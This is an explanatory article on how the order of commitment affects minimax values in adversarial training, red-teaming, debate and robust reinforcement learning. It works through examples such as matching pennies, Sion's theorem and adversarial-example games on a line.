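# When the order of moves matters in adversarial training and red-teaming games

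## What does it mean to move first or second?

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model robust. During training, an attacker alters the model's inputs to cause mistakes, and the model learns from the altered inputs. Other AI safety methods have a similar structure. In red-teaming, people or programs look for prompts that make a language model misbehave, so that its developers can fix it. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Prover-verifier training pairs a model that writes solutions with a model that learns to check them. Robust reinforcement learning trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to do well even in the worst of a range of environments.

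Each method centres on a number that one side tries to make small and the other tries to make large. Yu (2022), in *Minimax*, a chapter of lecture notes on optimisation, calls the side that minimises the loss the defender and the side that maximises it the attacker. Robust learning then means finding the model with the smallest loss after the attacker has altered the data to make that loss as large as possible. Yu also gives the swapped problem, in which the attacker acts first and the defender responds. The two problems have the same models, attacks and loss, but their answers can differ.

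Much of the theory behind these methods comes from games in which both players act at once, so neither moves first. In *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2020), Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan argue that this is the wrong model for adversarial training, because in its standard form one player picks a classifier and a second player then picks noise to undermine that classifier. They add that for the kind of losses neural networks produce, the two orders of play do not in general give the same value.

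### The coin game

A game with one coin shows the difference. The defender lays the coin heads up or tails up, and the attacker names a side. The defender loses 1 if the attacker names the side facing up, and 0 otherwise.

| | Attacker names heads | Attacker names tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender lays heads** | 1 | 0 |
| **Defender lays tails** | 0 | 1 |

This is a zero-sum game, meaning one player's gain equals the other's loss. Suppose the defender commits first, so the attacker knows which side is up before naming one. The attacker names that side, and the loss is 1 whichever side the defender chose. This loss is the defender-first value, the minimum over defenders of the maximum over attackers. The inner operation in this expression belongs to the player who moves second, because that player's choice can depend on the first player's.

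If the attacker commits first, the defender knows the guess and can lay the other side up, which brings the loss to 0. This is the attacker-first value, the maximum over attackers of the minimum loss over defenders. The duality gap is the defender-first value minus the attacker-first value. Here it is 1 − 0 = 1, the largest possible gap when losses lie between 0 and 1.

Game theorists call this game matching pennies and usually set the stakes at plus and minus one. Endriss (2024), in *Zero-Sum Games*, counts winnings instead of losses and finds that a player who cannot randomise gets −1 by going first and 1 by going second. The gap here is 2 only because the stakes are twice as large.

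A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed strategy of the other player. If the coin shows heads, for example, the attacker's best response is to name heads. A Nash equilibrium, also called a saddle point in a zero-sum game, is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. The table contains no such pair, because the defender would rather turn the coin over in the two cells with a 1, and the attacker would rather name the other side in the two cells with a 0. Neither player has a dominant strategy, which is one that is best whatever the other player does. If the defender could also keep the coin in a pocket and lose nothing, doing so would be a dominant strategy, and the order of moves would no longer matter.

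The fourth term is Stackelberg equilibrium, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described markets in which one firm acts before its rivals. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, anticipating that the other, the follower, will see it and play a best response. In the coin game, if the defender leads, it places the coin on either side and the attacker names that side. If the attacker leads, it guesses either side and the defender shows the opposite. The game therefore has Stackelberg equilibria for both orders, even though it has no Nash equilibrium in single, fixed choices.

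The order of moves can also matter in continuous games. Jin and colleagues use the function sin(x + y), where the defender picks x and the attacker picks y, to show that a smooth loss can lack a Nash equilibrium. Whoever moves second can set x + y to any value, so the loss is 1 if the attacker moves second and −1 if the defender does. They also show that, for a fixed order of moves, an optimal pair of strategies always exists when the loss is continuous and the strategy sets are closed and bounded.

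### Hiding the coin toss

So far each player has used a pure strategy, a single fixed choice. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over choices. Suppose the defender tosses the coin so that it lands heads with probability p, and the attacker knows p but not the result. The defender's expected loss is p if the attacker names heads and 1 − p if the attacker names tails, so the attacker's best response causes the larger of the two losses. A defender who picks p = 0.6, for example, loses 0.6 on average. The defender minimizes this loss by choosing p = 1/2, which lowers the defender-first value from 1 to 1/2.

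The same calculation applies when the attacker commits first. If the attacker names heads with probability q, the defender can hold the expected loss to the smaller of q and 1 − q, so the attacker does best with q = 1/2. This raises the attacker-first value from 0 to 1/2 and closes the gap between the two orders of play. The players are in a Nash equilibrium when both toss fair coins. Always naming heads is also a best response to a fair coin, since every guess has an expected payoff of 1/2. But that pair of strategies is not an equilibrium, because the defender could switch to tails and reduce the loss to 0.

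Roth (2026), in *Zero Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem*, works through a less symmetrical case. The attacker chooses a row and the defender a column, and the defender's losses are 3 and −1 in the first row, −2 and 1 in the second. With pure strategies, the defender-first value is 1 and the attacker-first value is −1. With mixed strategies, both values are 1/7. The attacker can commit to this value by announcing probabilities of 3/7 and 4/7 for the two rows, which gives the defender the same expected loss in either column. The defender can do so by announcing 2/7 and 5/7 for the two columns. Announcing the right mixed strategy therefore doesn't put the leader at a disadvantage here, but an attacker who announced 1/2 for each row would get only 0. Minimax theorems give general conditions under which the two values agree.

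The fair coin helps the defender only if the attacker can't see the result before naming a side. Otherwise, the value returns to 1. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) distinguishes committing to a mixed strategy from randomising over which pure strategy to commit to, because in the second case the follower sees the outcome of the draw. An attacker who can't see the toss needs one guess that does well on average over both outcomes, while an attacker who can see it picks the best guess for each. The defender's expected loss with a visible toss is therefore the average of the worst cases. That average can never be lower than the worst case of the best pure strategy, so a leader gains nothing from a draw that the follower can see. Likewise, a randomised classifier helps the defender only if the attacker can't see the draw before choosing an attack.

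### Why the follower never does worse

In both versions of the coin game, the defender-first value was at least as large as the attacker-first value. This holds for every loss function and is called weak duality. The University of Michigan course notes page *Minimax theorems* gives an elementary proof. Let L(x, y) be the loss when the defender plays x and the attacker plays y, and let g(y) be the smallest loss the defender can reach against y.

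1. By the definition of a minimum, g(y) ≤ L(x, y) for every x and every y.
2. Taking the maximum over y on both sides gives: max over y of g(y) ≤ max over y of L(x, y), for every x.
3. The left side does not depend on x, so the inequality also holds for the x that makes the right side smallest: max over y of min over x of L(x, y) ≤ min over x of max over y of L(x, y).

The proof doesn't require convexity, continuity or any assumption about how clever the players are. For infinite strategy sets, where a best choice may not exist, least upper and greatest lower bounds replace the maximum and minimum. In words, the follower can always play whatever it would have played as leader, and it may have a better option.

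The proof requires both values to come from the same two strategy sets. Suppose an attacker who prepares in advance has time to name both sides of the coin, while one who waits for the defender has time only to say "heads". The attacker-first value is then 1, and the defender-first value is 0 because the defender lays tails. The difference of −1 doesn't contradict weak duality, because the two values come from games with different strategy sets. The same mismatch can occur in practice if one evaluation gives its attackers a month of computing time and another gives them an hour.

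If the game has a Nash equilibrium, the gap is zero. At an equilibrium with loss v, the defender's strategy keeps the loss at or below v against every attacker, so the defender-first value is at most v. The attacker's strategy keeps the loss at or above v against every defender, so the attacker-first value is at least v. By weak duality, the attacker-first value cannot exceed the defender-first value, so both equal v. The order in which the players choose their strategies therefore does not matter at an equilibrium, which *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2021) gives as a reason to look for equilibria.

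Outside zero-sum games, moving first can be an advantage. In an example from Conitzer, player 1 chooses up or down and player 2 chooses left or right. Up earns player 1 more than down whether player 2 plays left (1 instead of 0) or right (3 instead of 2). Player 2 earns 1 for playing left against up or right against down, and 0 otherwise. If they move simultaneously, player 1 plays up, player 2 expects this and plays left, and each gets 1. If player 1 can commit to down first, player 2 plays right and player 1 gets 2. Player 1 does even better by committing to a mixed strategy that plays down slightly more than half the time. Player 2 still plays right, and player 1 gets close to 2.5 on average.

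Commitment has to bind the leader, and the follower has to see it. If player 1 merely announced down, player 2 would expect a switch to up, because switching would earn player 1 one more unit. In a zero-sum game, commitment gives the leader no such advantage. Conitzer notes that the best mixed strategies to commit to in these games are the same as the Nash equilibrium strategies.

### The order of commitment and the order of turns

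"Moving first" can refer to the order of commitment, in which players fix their strategies, or the order of turns, in which they act while carrying those strategies out. In work on language models, the player who is first in one order is often second in the other. A strategy is a complete plan that specifies what a player will do in every situation it may meet. Machine-learning theory commonly treats a neural network's weights as the player's strategy.

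Suppose a developer finishes training a chatbot in March, and an attacker studies it in April before opening a conversation. In the conversation, the model moves second because it replies to the attacker's prompt. But the developer had already committed to the model's weights in March, so in that sense the model moved first. The weights stay the same until the developer trains the model again, so an attacker who finds a weak spot can keep using it until then.

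A game can also have an order of commitment without an order of turns. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (2021) describes a game in which the leader commits first by revealing a policy. Both players then act at the same time, so the follower knows the policy but cannot see the action the leader has drawn from it.

The order of turns determines which plans are available to each player, and the order of commitment determines who chooses a plan knowing the other's. In the coin game, if the attacker names a side aloud before the defender lays the coin, the defender has four pure strategies: always heads, always tails, copy the guess, or do the opposite of the guess. "Do the opposite" never loses, so it is a dominant strategy, and the value is 0 whichever player commits first. The defender could publish this plan in advance without harm. If instead the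 defender lays the coin in plain view before the attacker speaks, the attacker's dominant strategy is to name the side that is up, and the value is 1 for both orders of commitment.

Moving last helps only a player who can adapt to the other player's move. If a defender hears the guess but can only play "always heads" or "always tails", the game reduces to the original table, with values of 1 and 0, even though the defender moves second. A language model is probably closer to this limited defender than to the ideal one. It reads every prompt before it replies, but no known training method makes it reply correctly to every prompt, so it still matters whether the attacker chose the prompts before or after seeing the model.

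Tests of a finished system differ in whether the attacker responds to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) contrasts static tests, which reuse a fixed set of attacks, with tests by adaptive attackers, who change their strategy to counter the defence's design. In the coin game, a static test is like writing down a guess before the defender lays the coin, or without regard to where it lies.

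The table below gives both orders of moves for these two tests and for the usual formulations of three training methods. In robust reinforcement learning, "nature" is the usual name for the imagined opponent who sets the environment.

| Method | Who commits first | What the other side sees before it commits | Turns within one play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The classifier, in the problem as written | The attacker sees the classifier | Altered input, then label |
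| Static test | The attacker | The defender may know these attacks or similar ones | Prompt, then reply |
| Adaptive test | The defender | The attacker sees the finished defence or can probe it | Prompt, then reply, often over many attempts |
| Debate | The judge; neither debater leads the other | Both debaters can learn how the judge decides | Arguments, in alternation or at once, then a verdict |
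| Robust reinforcement learning | The policy | Nature sees the policy and picks the worst environment for it | Action, then new state, over and over |

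## When can min and max be swapped, and what breaks the swap?

In the coin game, hidden random choice closed the gap between the two orders of play. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that it does so in every finite zero-sum game. Let L(i, j) be the loss when the defender plays pure strategy i and the attacker plays pure strategy j. If the defender plays i with probability p(i) and the attacker plays j with probability q(j), the expected loss is the sum of p(i) q(j) L(i, j) over all pairs. Von Neumann's theorem states:

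min over p of max over q of the expected loss = max over q of min over p of the expected loss.

The number on both sides of the equation is the value of the game. Holzman (2025), in *The Minimax Property in Infinite Two-Person Win-Lose Games*, explains each side as a case where one player commits to a mixed strategy and the other plays a best response, knowing the probabilities but not the result of the draw. The theorem shows that mixed strategies remove the advantage of choosing after learning the opponent's strategy.

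The table of losses doesn't need any particular structure. If a developer picks one of 50 filters and an attacker picks one of 10,000 stored prompts, the game has a value as long as both can randomise in secret. But the theorem requires each player to have a finite list of strategies, and many games in machine learning have infinitely many, such as all the possible settings of a network's weights.

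### Sion's conditions

Thirty years later, Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, proved a version that covers infinite strategy sets and doesn't require anyone to randomise. The two values agree under these conditions:

- Both strategy sets are convex, so any blend of two allowed strategies is also allowed.
- At least one of the sets is compact. When a strategy is a finite list of numbers, this means that the set is closed and bounded: the player can't run off to infinity, and the set includes its own edges.
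- The loss is quasi-convex in the defender's strategy. Against a fixed attack, a blend of two defences is never worse for the defender than the worse of the two.
- The loss is quasi-concave in the attacker's strategy. Against a fixed defence, a blend of two attacks never does less damage than the weaker of the two.
- The loss is semicontinuous, which rules out certain jumps. If a sequence of defences keeps the loss at or below some level against a given attack, so does the defence that the sequence approaches. If a sequence of attacks keeps the loss at or above some level against a given defence, so does the attack that the sequence approaches.

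Von Neumann's theorem is a special case because the mixed strategies over a finite list form a convex, compact set, and the expected loss is linear in each player's probabilities, which makes it both quasi-convex and quasi-concave.

Quasi-convexity is a weaker condition than convexity, but Yu warns that a sum of quasi-convex functions may not be quasi-convex, a problem that does not arise with convex functions. This matters in machine learning because a training loss is usually a sum over many examples, so the loss on each example might be quasi-convex while the total is not.

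A proof in Yu's notes shows what each condition contributes. Suppose the defender-first value is above some number β, so for every defence there is an attack that pushes the loss above β. The attacker wants a single attack that does this, or very nearly, against every defence. Say a defence works against an attack if it holds the loss to β or less.

1. If the defender's set is compact, the attacker needs only a finite list of attacks, chosen so that no defence works against all of them.
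2. Suppose the list has two attacks, A and B. The defences that work against A and those that work against B then form two separate groups.
3. Take an attack C on the line between A and B. By quasi-concavity, any defence that works against C also works against A or B, so it belongs to one of the two groups. By quasi-convexity, the defences that work against C form one connected piece, so they all lie in the same group.
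4. Slide C from A to B. At the start the defences that work against C are in A's group, and at the end they are in B's. Semicontinuity prevents a sudden switch between the groups. Somewhere along the line, therefore, C pushes the loss above β, or to within any chosen margin of it, against every defence.
5. Repeating the argument reduces a longer list to a single attack.

An attacker who commits first can then do as well as one who waits, up to a margin as small as one likes.

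### The wrong curvature

Curvature alone breaks the swap for sin(x + y), the function from the previous section. Let the defender's x and the attacker's y each range from 0 to 2π. Both sets are convex and compact, and the loss is continuous. The follower can still reach any point on the sine wave, so the defender-first value is 1 and the attacker-first value is −1. The loss is not quasi-convex in x. When y = 0, it is 0 at both x = 0 and x = π, but 1 at their midpoint, x = π/2. Jin and colleagues prove that no pure equilibrium exists from the second derivatives, which are the same in x and in y. Wherever the loss is at a minimum in x, it is also at a minimum in y, so the attacker can raise it by moving.

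Mixed strategies make the two values equal in this game. If either player draws a number uniformly between 0 and 2π, the expected loss is 0 whatever the other does, so both values become 0. The same approach works for many infinite games. *Solutions for Zero-Sum Two-Player Games with Noncompact Decision Sets and Unbounded Payoffs* (2017) describes a general existence result whose proof applies Sion's theorem to the players' mixed strategies. Its conditions include compact strategy sets and a payoff bounded from above or below.

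The wrong curvature on one side is enough to make the loss depend on who moves first. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2020), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-convex Smooth Games*, give the loss x⁴/4 − x²/2 + xy, which is linear in the attacker's y but not convex in the defender's x. If the defender commits first to any x other than 0, the attacker can make xy as large as it likes, so the defender chooses x = 0 and the loss is 0. If the attacker commits first, its best choice is y = 0. The defender then minimizes the loss by choosing x = 1 or x = −1, and the loss is −1/4.

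In their version, x and y can be any real numbers, but the gap of 1/4 remains when both are restricted to between −1 and 1, so the lack of compactness doesn't cause it. Only the defender needs to randomise here. If the defender secretly chooses between x = 1 and x = −1 with a fair coin toss, the average of xy is zero and the expected loss is −1/4 against every y.

### No largest number

Randomising doesn't help in the "larger number game", a standard counterexample that Holzman describes. Each player names a positive whole number and the larger number wins. Say the attacker also wins ties, and the loss is 1 if the attacker wins and 0 otherwise.

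Suppose the attacker commits to a mixed strategy that names 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. A defender who knows this can name 11, and the attacker then wins only if it draws 11 or more, which has probability 1/1,024. The defender can make this probability as small as it likes by naming a larger number. The same is true of any other distribution, because its probabilities add up to 1, so the probability of drawing n or more approaches 0 as n grows. The attacker-first value is therefore 0. By the same reasoning with the roles reversed, the defender-first value is 1. The gap between the two values is the largest possible, even though the players can use mixed strategies.

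The game has no gap if only one player has a limit, which is consistent with Sion's theorem, since it requires only one of the two sets to be compact. If only the defender is limited to 100, the attacker names 100 and wins in either order. If only the attacker is limited to 100, the defender names 101 and the loss is 0 in either order.

Holzman shows that this example accounts for a large family of failures in win-lose games, which always end with one winner and one loser. The two values agree in such a game, and in every game formed by deleting pure strategies from either side, if and only if none of these games is the larger number game with its strategies relabeled. Hanneke, Livni and Moran had earlier proved this under an extra condition on the game's complexity. One can therefore look for possible failures in an infinite win-lose game by looking for an infinite sequence of strategies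 in which each player can always outbid the other. A contest over computing power would have this form if neither side had a budget, but in practice both do.

### Jumps in the loss

Sion gives an example that satisfies every condition except semicontinuity. Both players name a number from 0 to 1. The defender loses nothing by naming 0 when the attacker's number is below 1/2, or by naming 1 when it is 1/2 or more, and loses 1 otherwise. If the attacker commits first, the defender can always name the correct endpoint and lose nothing. If the defender commits first, the attacker can always choose a number that makes the loss 1. This is essentially the coin game with numbers in place of heads and tails, and a fair coin toss again brings both values to 1/2.

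Some games whose payoffs jump have no value even in mixed strategies. Sion and Philip Wolfe published one in 1957. The attacker names x and the defender names y, both from 0 to 1. The attacker loses 1 if y is strictly between x and x + 1/2, gets 0 if y equals x or x + 1/2, and wins 1 otherwise. With mixed strategies, the attacker-first value is 1/3 and the defender-first value is 3/7.

Such a gap is easy to miss on a computer. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* restricts both players to evenly spaced points. Each of these finite games has a value by von Neumann's theorem, so the gap disappears. If the points divide the interval into an even number of steps, the value is 2/5, however fine the grid. If the number of steps is odd, the value is 1/3, 2/5, 3/7 or 1/2, depending on how the grid version treats the jump at x + 1/2, and 1/2 is higher than both values of the original game.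 A finite list of strategies can therefore misrepresent the full game when the loss has jumps, as it does if a classifier is simply right or wrong.

### When one player's choice limits the other's

Sion's theorem assumes that each player's options stay the same whatever the other does. Goktas, Zhao and Greenwald (2022), in *Robust No-Regret Learning in Min-Max Stackelberg Games*, study games without this property. In one of their examples, the defender picks x and the attacker picks y, both from −1 to 1, subject to x + y ≤ 1. The loss is x² + y + 1, which is convex in x and linear in y, so it meets the theorem's curvature conditions.

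Suppose the defender commits first. If x ≥ 0, the attacker's best reply is the largest y still allowed, y = 1 − x, which makes the loss x² − x + 2. The defender minimises this by choosing x = 1/2, so the attacker can choose y no higher than 1/2, and the loss is 7/4. A negative x would let the attacker choose y = 1, for a loss above 2.

Now suppose the attacker commits first, and the defender has to respect the limit. The attacker picks y = 1. The defender's best reply is x = 0, which the limit allows, and the loss is 2. The attacker-first value is higher than the defender-first value. Weak duality doesn't apply, because the leader's choice changes the moves available to the follower. When the defender goes first, moving to x = 1/2 slightly raises the loss from x² but tightens the limit on the attacker.

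The size of the effect depends on the limit. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (Goktas and Greenwald, 2021) uses the same loss with the stricter limit x + y ≤ 0. The loss is then 3/4 if the defender moves first and 3 if the attacker moves first. An attacker who commits to y = 1 forces the defender to choose x = −1.

One way to recover the swap is to replace the rule with a penalty. In the 2022 example, let the attacker choose any y from −1 to 1, but subtract x + y − 1 from the loss. This lowers the loss when x + y is above the limit of 1 and raises it when x + y is below. The y terms cancel, which leaves x² − x + 2, and the value is 7/4 in either order. Goktas and colleagues prove that a suitable penalty exists for a broad class of convex-concave games, but using it requires knowing it in advance. *Convex-Concave Zero-sum Markov Stackelberg Games* (2024) notes that computing the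 leader's best strategy directly is NP-hard in general, even for convex sets, a convex-concave loss and linear limits. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

In AI safety, whether the players' sets of moves depend on each other is partly a matter of how we describe the game. Suppose a developer installs a filter in front of a language model. If we say that the filter shrinks the attacker's set of prompts, weak duality may fail. If we instead say that the attacker may send any prompt but a blocked prompt causes no loss, both sets are fixed and weak duality holds.

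### Why neural networks fail the test

A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its weights, as an example with two weights shows. The network multiplies its input x by a and then by b, so it outputs abx. Suppose the correct output is x. The weights a = b = 1 give a perfect network, and so do a = b = −1. Their average is a = b = 0, which makes the network output 0 for every input. The average of two perfect defences therefore has a higher loss than either, so the loss isn't even quasi-convex. Larger networks have many more such cases, because rearranging the units inside a layer doesn't change what the network computes.

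In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator produces artificial samples and a discriminator tries to tell them from real data. Gidel and colleagues find that a GAN in its usual form fails Sion's conditions in two ways. First, the weights can grow without limit, so their sets are not compact, but capping the weights fixes this. Second, the payoff does not have the required curvature in the weights. A cap does not fix this, because the problem comes from how weights determine a network's behaviour.

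Choosing randomly between networks removes the obstacle of a nonconvex loss. If the defender uses network A with probability p and network B otherwise, the expected loss against a fixed attacker is p times A's loss plus (1 − p) times B's loss. This is linear in p even when the loss is nonconvex in the weights. Several earlier papers on GANs solved the problem this way, using probability distributions over all possible weights. Gidel and colleagues object that such distributions are impractical to work with, and that developers normally train a single pair of networks.

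Their alternative is to average the networks' outputs. The two perfect networks above both output x, so the average of their outputs is also x. In a Wasserstein GAN, a common variant, the payoff is the discriminator's average output on real data minus its average output on generated data. This payoff is linear in the discriminator's outputs and in the distribution of generated samples, but not in either network's weights.

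The sine game has the same hidden structure. By the addition formula, sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. Choosing x amounts to choosing the point (sin x, cos x) on a circle, choosing y works the same way, and the loss is linear in each point. But a circle is not convex, because the average of two opposite points is the centre, which no single x can reach. If both players could choose any point in the disc, they would choose the centre and the value would be 0. For neural networks, it therefore matters whether one network can reproduce an average of several others.

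### One large network in place of many

The limited-capacity minimax theorem of Gidel and colleagues shows that min and max can be approximately swapped if the players' networks are large enough. The theorem assumes that the payoff is linear in what each player's network represents, which may be a function or a probability distribution. The weights must be bounded, and the payoff must not change too abruptly as they vary. A network that represents a distribution must also use ReLUs, which are units that output zero for negative inputs, and must turn one random number between 0 and 1 into a sample.

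The first of the proof's three steps is to let each player choose any average or mixture of small networks with q parameters each. The resulting strategy sets are convex, so the game has a value by Sion's theorem.

Second, a limited number of networks can come close to that value. The proof draws K networks at random from the ideal mixture and gives them equal weight. Against any one opponent, this sample probably performs about as well as the full mixture, just as a large opinion poll is probably close to the population's views. To cover every possible small opponent at once, K has to grow roughly in proportion to q, and also with 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error.

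Third, one large network can replace all K small ones. If the small networks represent functions, we can place them side by side, add their outputs and divide by K, which gives exactly their average in a network with Kq parameters. If they represent distributions, the large network chooses among them by dividing the range of its random input, from 0 to 1, into K equal parts and running a different small network on each. A ReLU network's output can't jump at the boundaries between the parts, so this version is approximate, with an error that shrinks as the bound on the weights grows.

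The result is a pair of networks x* and y*, each with p parameters, for which

max over small attackers y of L(x*, y) ≤ min over small defenders x of L(x, y*) + ε,

plus a small extra term when either network represents a distribution. If the defender commits to x* or the attacker commits to y*, and the follower may answer only with a small network, the order of commitment changes the loss by at most about ε. For two players who choose functions, the theorem guarantees that "small" includes networks with up to

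q = (ε / 2D) × √(p / ln(4G√p / ε))

parameters. Here D is the range of the payoff, and G limits how fast it changes with the weights.

The guarantee is weak at realistic network sizes. With p equal to one billion, ε = 0.1 and D = G = 1, q is about 420, so a billion-parameter network is guaranteed to hold its own only against opponents with a few hundred parameters. Raising G to one million, which allows a much less smooth payoff, lowers q only to about 300 because G appears inside a logarithm. Guaranteed protection against a billion-parameter opponent would take roughly 10²² parameters. Real networks may do much better than the proof guarantees.

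Gidel and colleagues also tried the idea on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields to win as many as possible. They trained one pair of small networks on a smoothed version with three battlefields. Each network turned 16 random numbers into a division of troops, whereas the theorem uses a single random number. As training went on, a best-responding opponent gained less and less against the trained network. The network learned to avoid splitting its troops evenly or concentrating them on one battlefield, both of which are easy to exploit. This suggests that single networks can approximate a good mixed strategy in practice, at least in a small game.

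The theorem is less applicable to adversarial training, which Gidel and colleagues describe as a Stackelberg game with the classifier as leader. The attacker usually searches directly for a harmful change to each input, so limiting the size of an attacker network would not restrict it. The theorem also requires a loss that is linear in the classifier's output, which the usual classification losses are not.

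## Does it matter whether the classifier or its attacker commits first?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Researchers treat this contest as a zero-sum game in which the defender picks a classifier and the attacker picks an alteration for every input. A budget, written ε, limits how much the attacker can alter each input. For small colour photographs, a common budget lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

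The loss in this game is the adversarial risk, which is the share of inputs on which the attacker can cause a mistake. For a single classifier h:

adversarial risk of h = average over inputs x with true label y of: max over x′ within ε of x of [1 if h(x′) ≠ y, otherwise 0].

When ε = 0, this is the ordinary error rate, or standard risk. The definition assumes that an alteration never changes the true label, even if the altered input is identical to one from another class. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, point out that the adversarial risk can therefore be zero only if the classes are at least 2ε apart.

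The defender can also use a mixture μ, drawing a classifier at random for each input:

adversarial risk of μ = average over inputs x with true label y of: max over x′ within ε of x of [the probability that a classifier drawn from μ mislabels x′].

The maximum is outside the probability because the attacker must choose one x′ before the classifier is drawn. The defender-first value is the smallest adversarial risk the defender can reach. For the attacker-first value, the defender picks the best classifier for data the attacker has already altered. The attacker may also randomize, moving an input to one place with some probability and to another otherwise.

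### Three points on a line

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. Half of the inputs are labeled minus and sit at 0. The other half are labeled plus and are split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker can move each input by up to 1.

The defender has two classifiers. The left classifier outputs plus to the left of −1/2, the right classifier outputs plus to the right of 1/2, and each outputs minus everywhere else. Without an attacker, each mislabels only the plus inputs on the opposite side, so its standard risk is 1/4.

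Against the left classifier, the attacker moves the minus inputs from 0 to −1, where the classifier outputs plus. It moves the plus inputs from −1 to 0, where the classifier outputs minus. The classifier already mislabels the plus inputs at 1, so it now gets every input wrong and the adversarial risk is 1. The right classifier is the mirror image of the left one, so its adversarial risk is also 1.

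The defender can also toss a fair coin for each input to choose between the two classifiers. Wherever the attacker moves a minus input, at least one classifier still labels it correctly, so the attacker succeeds at most half the time. The attacker always succeeds on plus inputs by moving them to 0, where both classifiers output minus. The adversarial risk of the mixture is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4.

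If the attacker commits first, it moves all the plus inputs to 0, which fools both classifiers. If it also sends all the minus inputs to 1, the defender chooses the left classifier, which still labels them minus, and the loss is 1/2. If the attacker instead sends each minus input to −1 or 1 with equal probability, either classifier mislabels half of them, and the loss is 3/4.

Without randomising, the loss is 1 when the defender commits first and 1/2 when the attacker does. With randomising, it is 3/4 in both orders. Meunier and colleagues prove that randomising makes the loss the same in both orders for any set of classifiers, provided that the loss function is bounded and satisfies a continuity condition like the one in Sion's theorem. In their game, the attacker always has an exact best strategy, but the defender may only be able to get arbitrarily close to one.

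Only the player who commits first needs to randomise. An attacker who knows the probabilities in a mixture of classifiers needs only one well-chosen alteration per input, and a defender responding to a committed attacker needs only one well-chosen classifier. A defender who commits first therefore gains exactly as much from mixing as a defender limited to single classifiers would gain from moving second.

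However, the two classifiers in the example are a poor selection. Suppose the defender may also use a classifier that labels every input plus. The attacker can't change its output, so the classifier mislabels only the minus inputs, and its adversarial risk is 1/2. This risk is lower than the mixture's, and the defender doesn't need to flip a coin.

No classifier can guarantee an error rate below 1/2, because an attacker who commits first can move all the plus inputs to 0 and leave the minus inputs there. Half the data at that point then has each label, so any classifier or mixture of classifiers is wrong half the time. Over all possible classifiers, the value is therefore 1/2 whichever side commits first, and the constant classifier and this attack form a pure Nash equilibrium. The gap in the original game came from the restriction to two classifiers.

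The constant classifier is just the right classifier with its threshold moved from 1/2 to somewhere below −2. It isn't very useful, since its standard risk is 1/2, compared with 1/4 for either of the others. It wins only because the attacker's budget is large enough to erase all the information in the inputs.

### What an attacker can force without seeing the classifier

Pydi and Jog show that the same thing happens in general when there are two labels and the defender can use any measurable classifier, which for practical purposes means any division of the input space into a plus region and a minus region. Their argument for equally common labels has an intuitive core:

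1. The attacker pairs up plus inputs with minus inputs that lie no more than 2ε apart.
2. It moves both members of each pair to the midpoint, which is at most ε away from each.
3. No classifier can tell the two members apart there, so it gets one of them wrong.
4. Let D be the smallest share of each class that any such pairing leaves out. The attacker can then force a loss of (1 − D)/2 on every classifier.

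The harder part of the proof is showing that the defender can hold the loss to this number, or arbitrarily close to it, with a single classifier that the attacker sees. In the line example, every plus input is within 2 of every minus input, so D = 0 and the value is 1/2.

Pydi and Jog prove that an exact pure equilibrium exists in Euclidean space. For more general spaces where any two points have a midpoint, they prove that approximate equilibria exist, in which neither player can gain more than a chosen small amount by changing strategy alone. They can't rely on Sion's theorem or related theorems, because two regions of the input space have no natural average.

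"Pure" describes the classifier better than the attacker. If the plus inputs in the line example are moved out to −2 and 2, each is exactly 2ε from the minus inputs, and the midpoints are −1 and 1. The attacker then has to send half of the minus inputs to each midpoint. If it sends them all to 1, the defender can label 1 minus and everything else plus, misclassifying only the plus inputs at 1, and the loss falls from 1/2 to 1/4. Pydi and Jog allow this split because a strategy in their game is a choice of how the altered data are distributed. In a large image collection, an attacker could often split a class without randomizing, by moving some images one way and similar images another way.

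### When attacks have a cost

Two years earlier, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *Randomization matters*. They proved that the game has no pure equilibrium and that, for any single classifier, some mixture does better. A shortage of classifiers doesn't explain the disagreement, because their defender could choose any classifier that takes the sign of a continuous function.

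The difference is in the attacker's goal. Pinot and colleagues subtract a penalty from the attacker's payoff for either the share of inputs it moves or the average distance it moves them. The penalty represents limited computing power or the risk of detection. They acknowledge that an equilibrium can exist without the penalty. For example, if the two classes form overlapping bell curves, the attacker can push every input as far as possible towards the boundary between them, and the defender has no reason to move the boundary. They regard this equilibrium as pathological because the attacker alters inputs even where it has no chance of changing the label.

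If the attacker is penalized for the share of inputs it moves, it moves only correctly labelled inputs near the boundary, and only to the other side. The strip just inside the plus region then contains only minus inputs, so the defender's best response is to relabel that strip as minus. This shifts the boundary, so the old attack is no longer the best one, and both players keep changing their strategies.

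The line example shows how large the effect is when the defender can use any classifier and the attacker incurs a penalty of 0.1 times the share of inputs it moves.

- If the defender commits first to labelling everything plus, the attacker leaves the data alone and the loss is 0.5. No other single classifier does better. One that labels all three points correctly does much worse, because the attacker can fool it on every input for a net loss of 0.9.
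- If the attacker commits first, its best plan is still to gather all the inputs at 0. This causes an error rate of 0.5 and costs 0.05 for moving half of the inputs, so the value is 0.45.
- If the defender can mix, it can label everything plus 90% of the time and use the classifier that is correct on all three points the other 10%. The attacker then gains nothing by moving any input, because each move raises the chance of an error by at most 0.1 and costs 0.1. The loss is 0.45.

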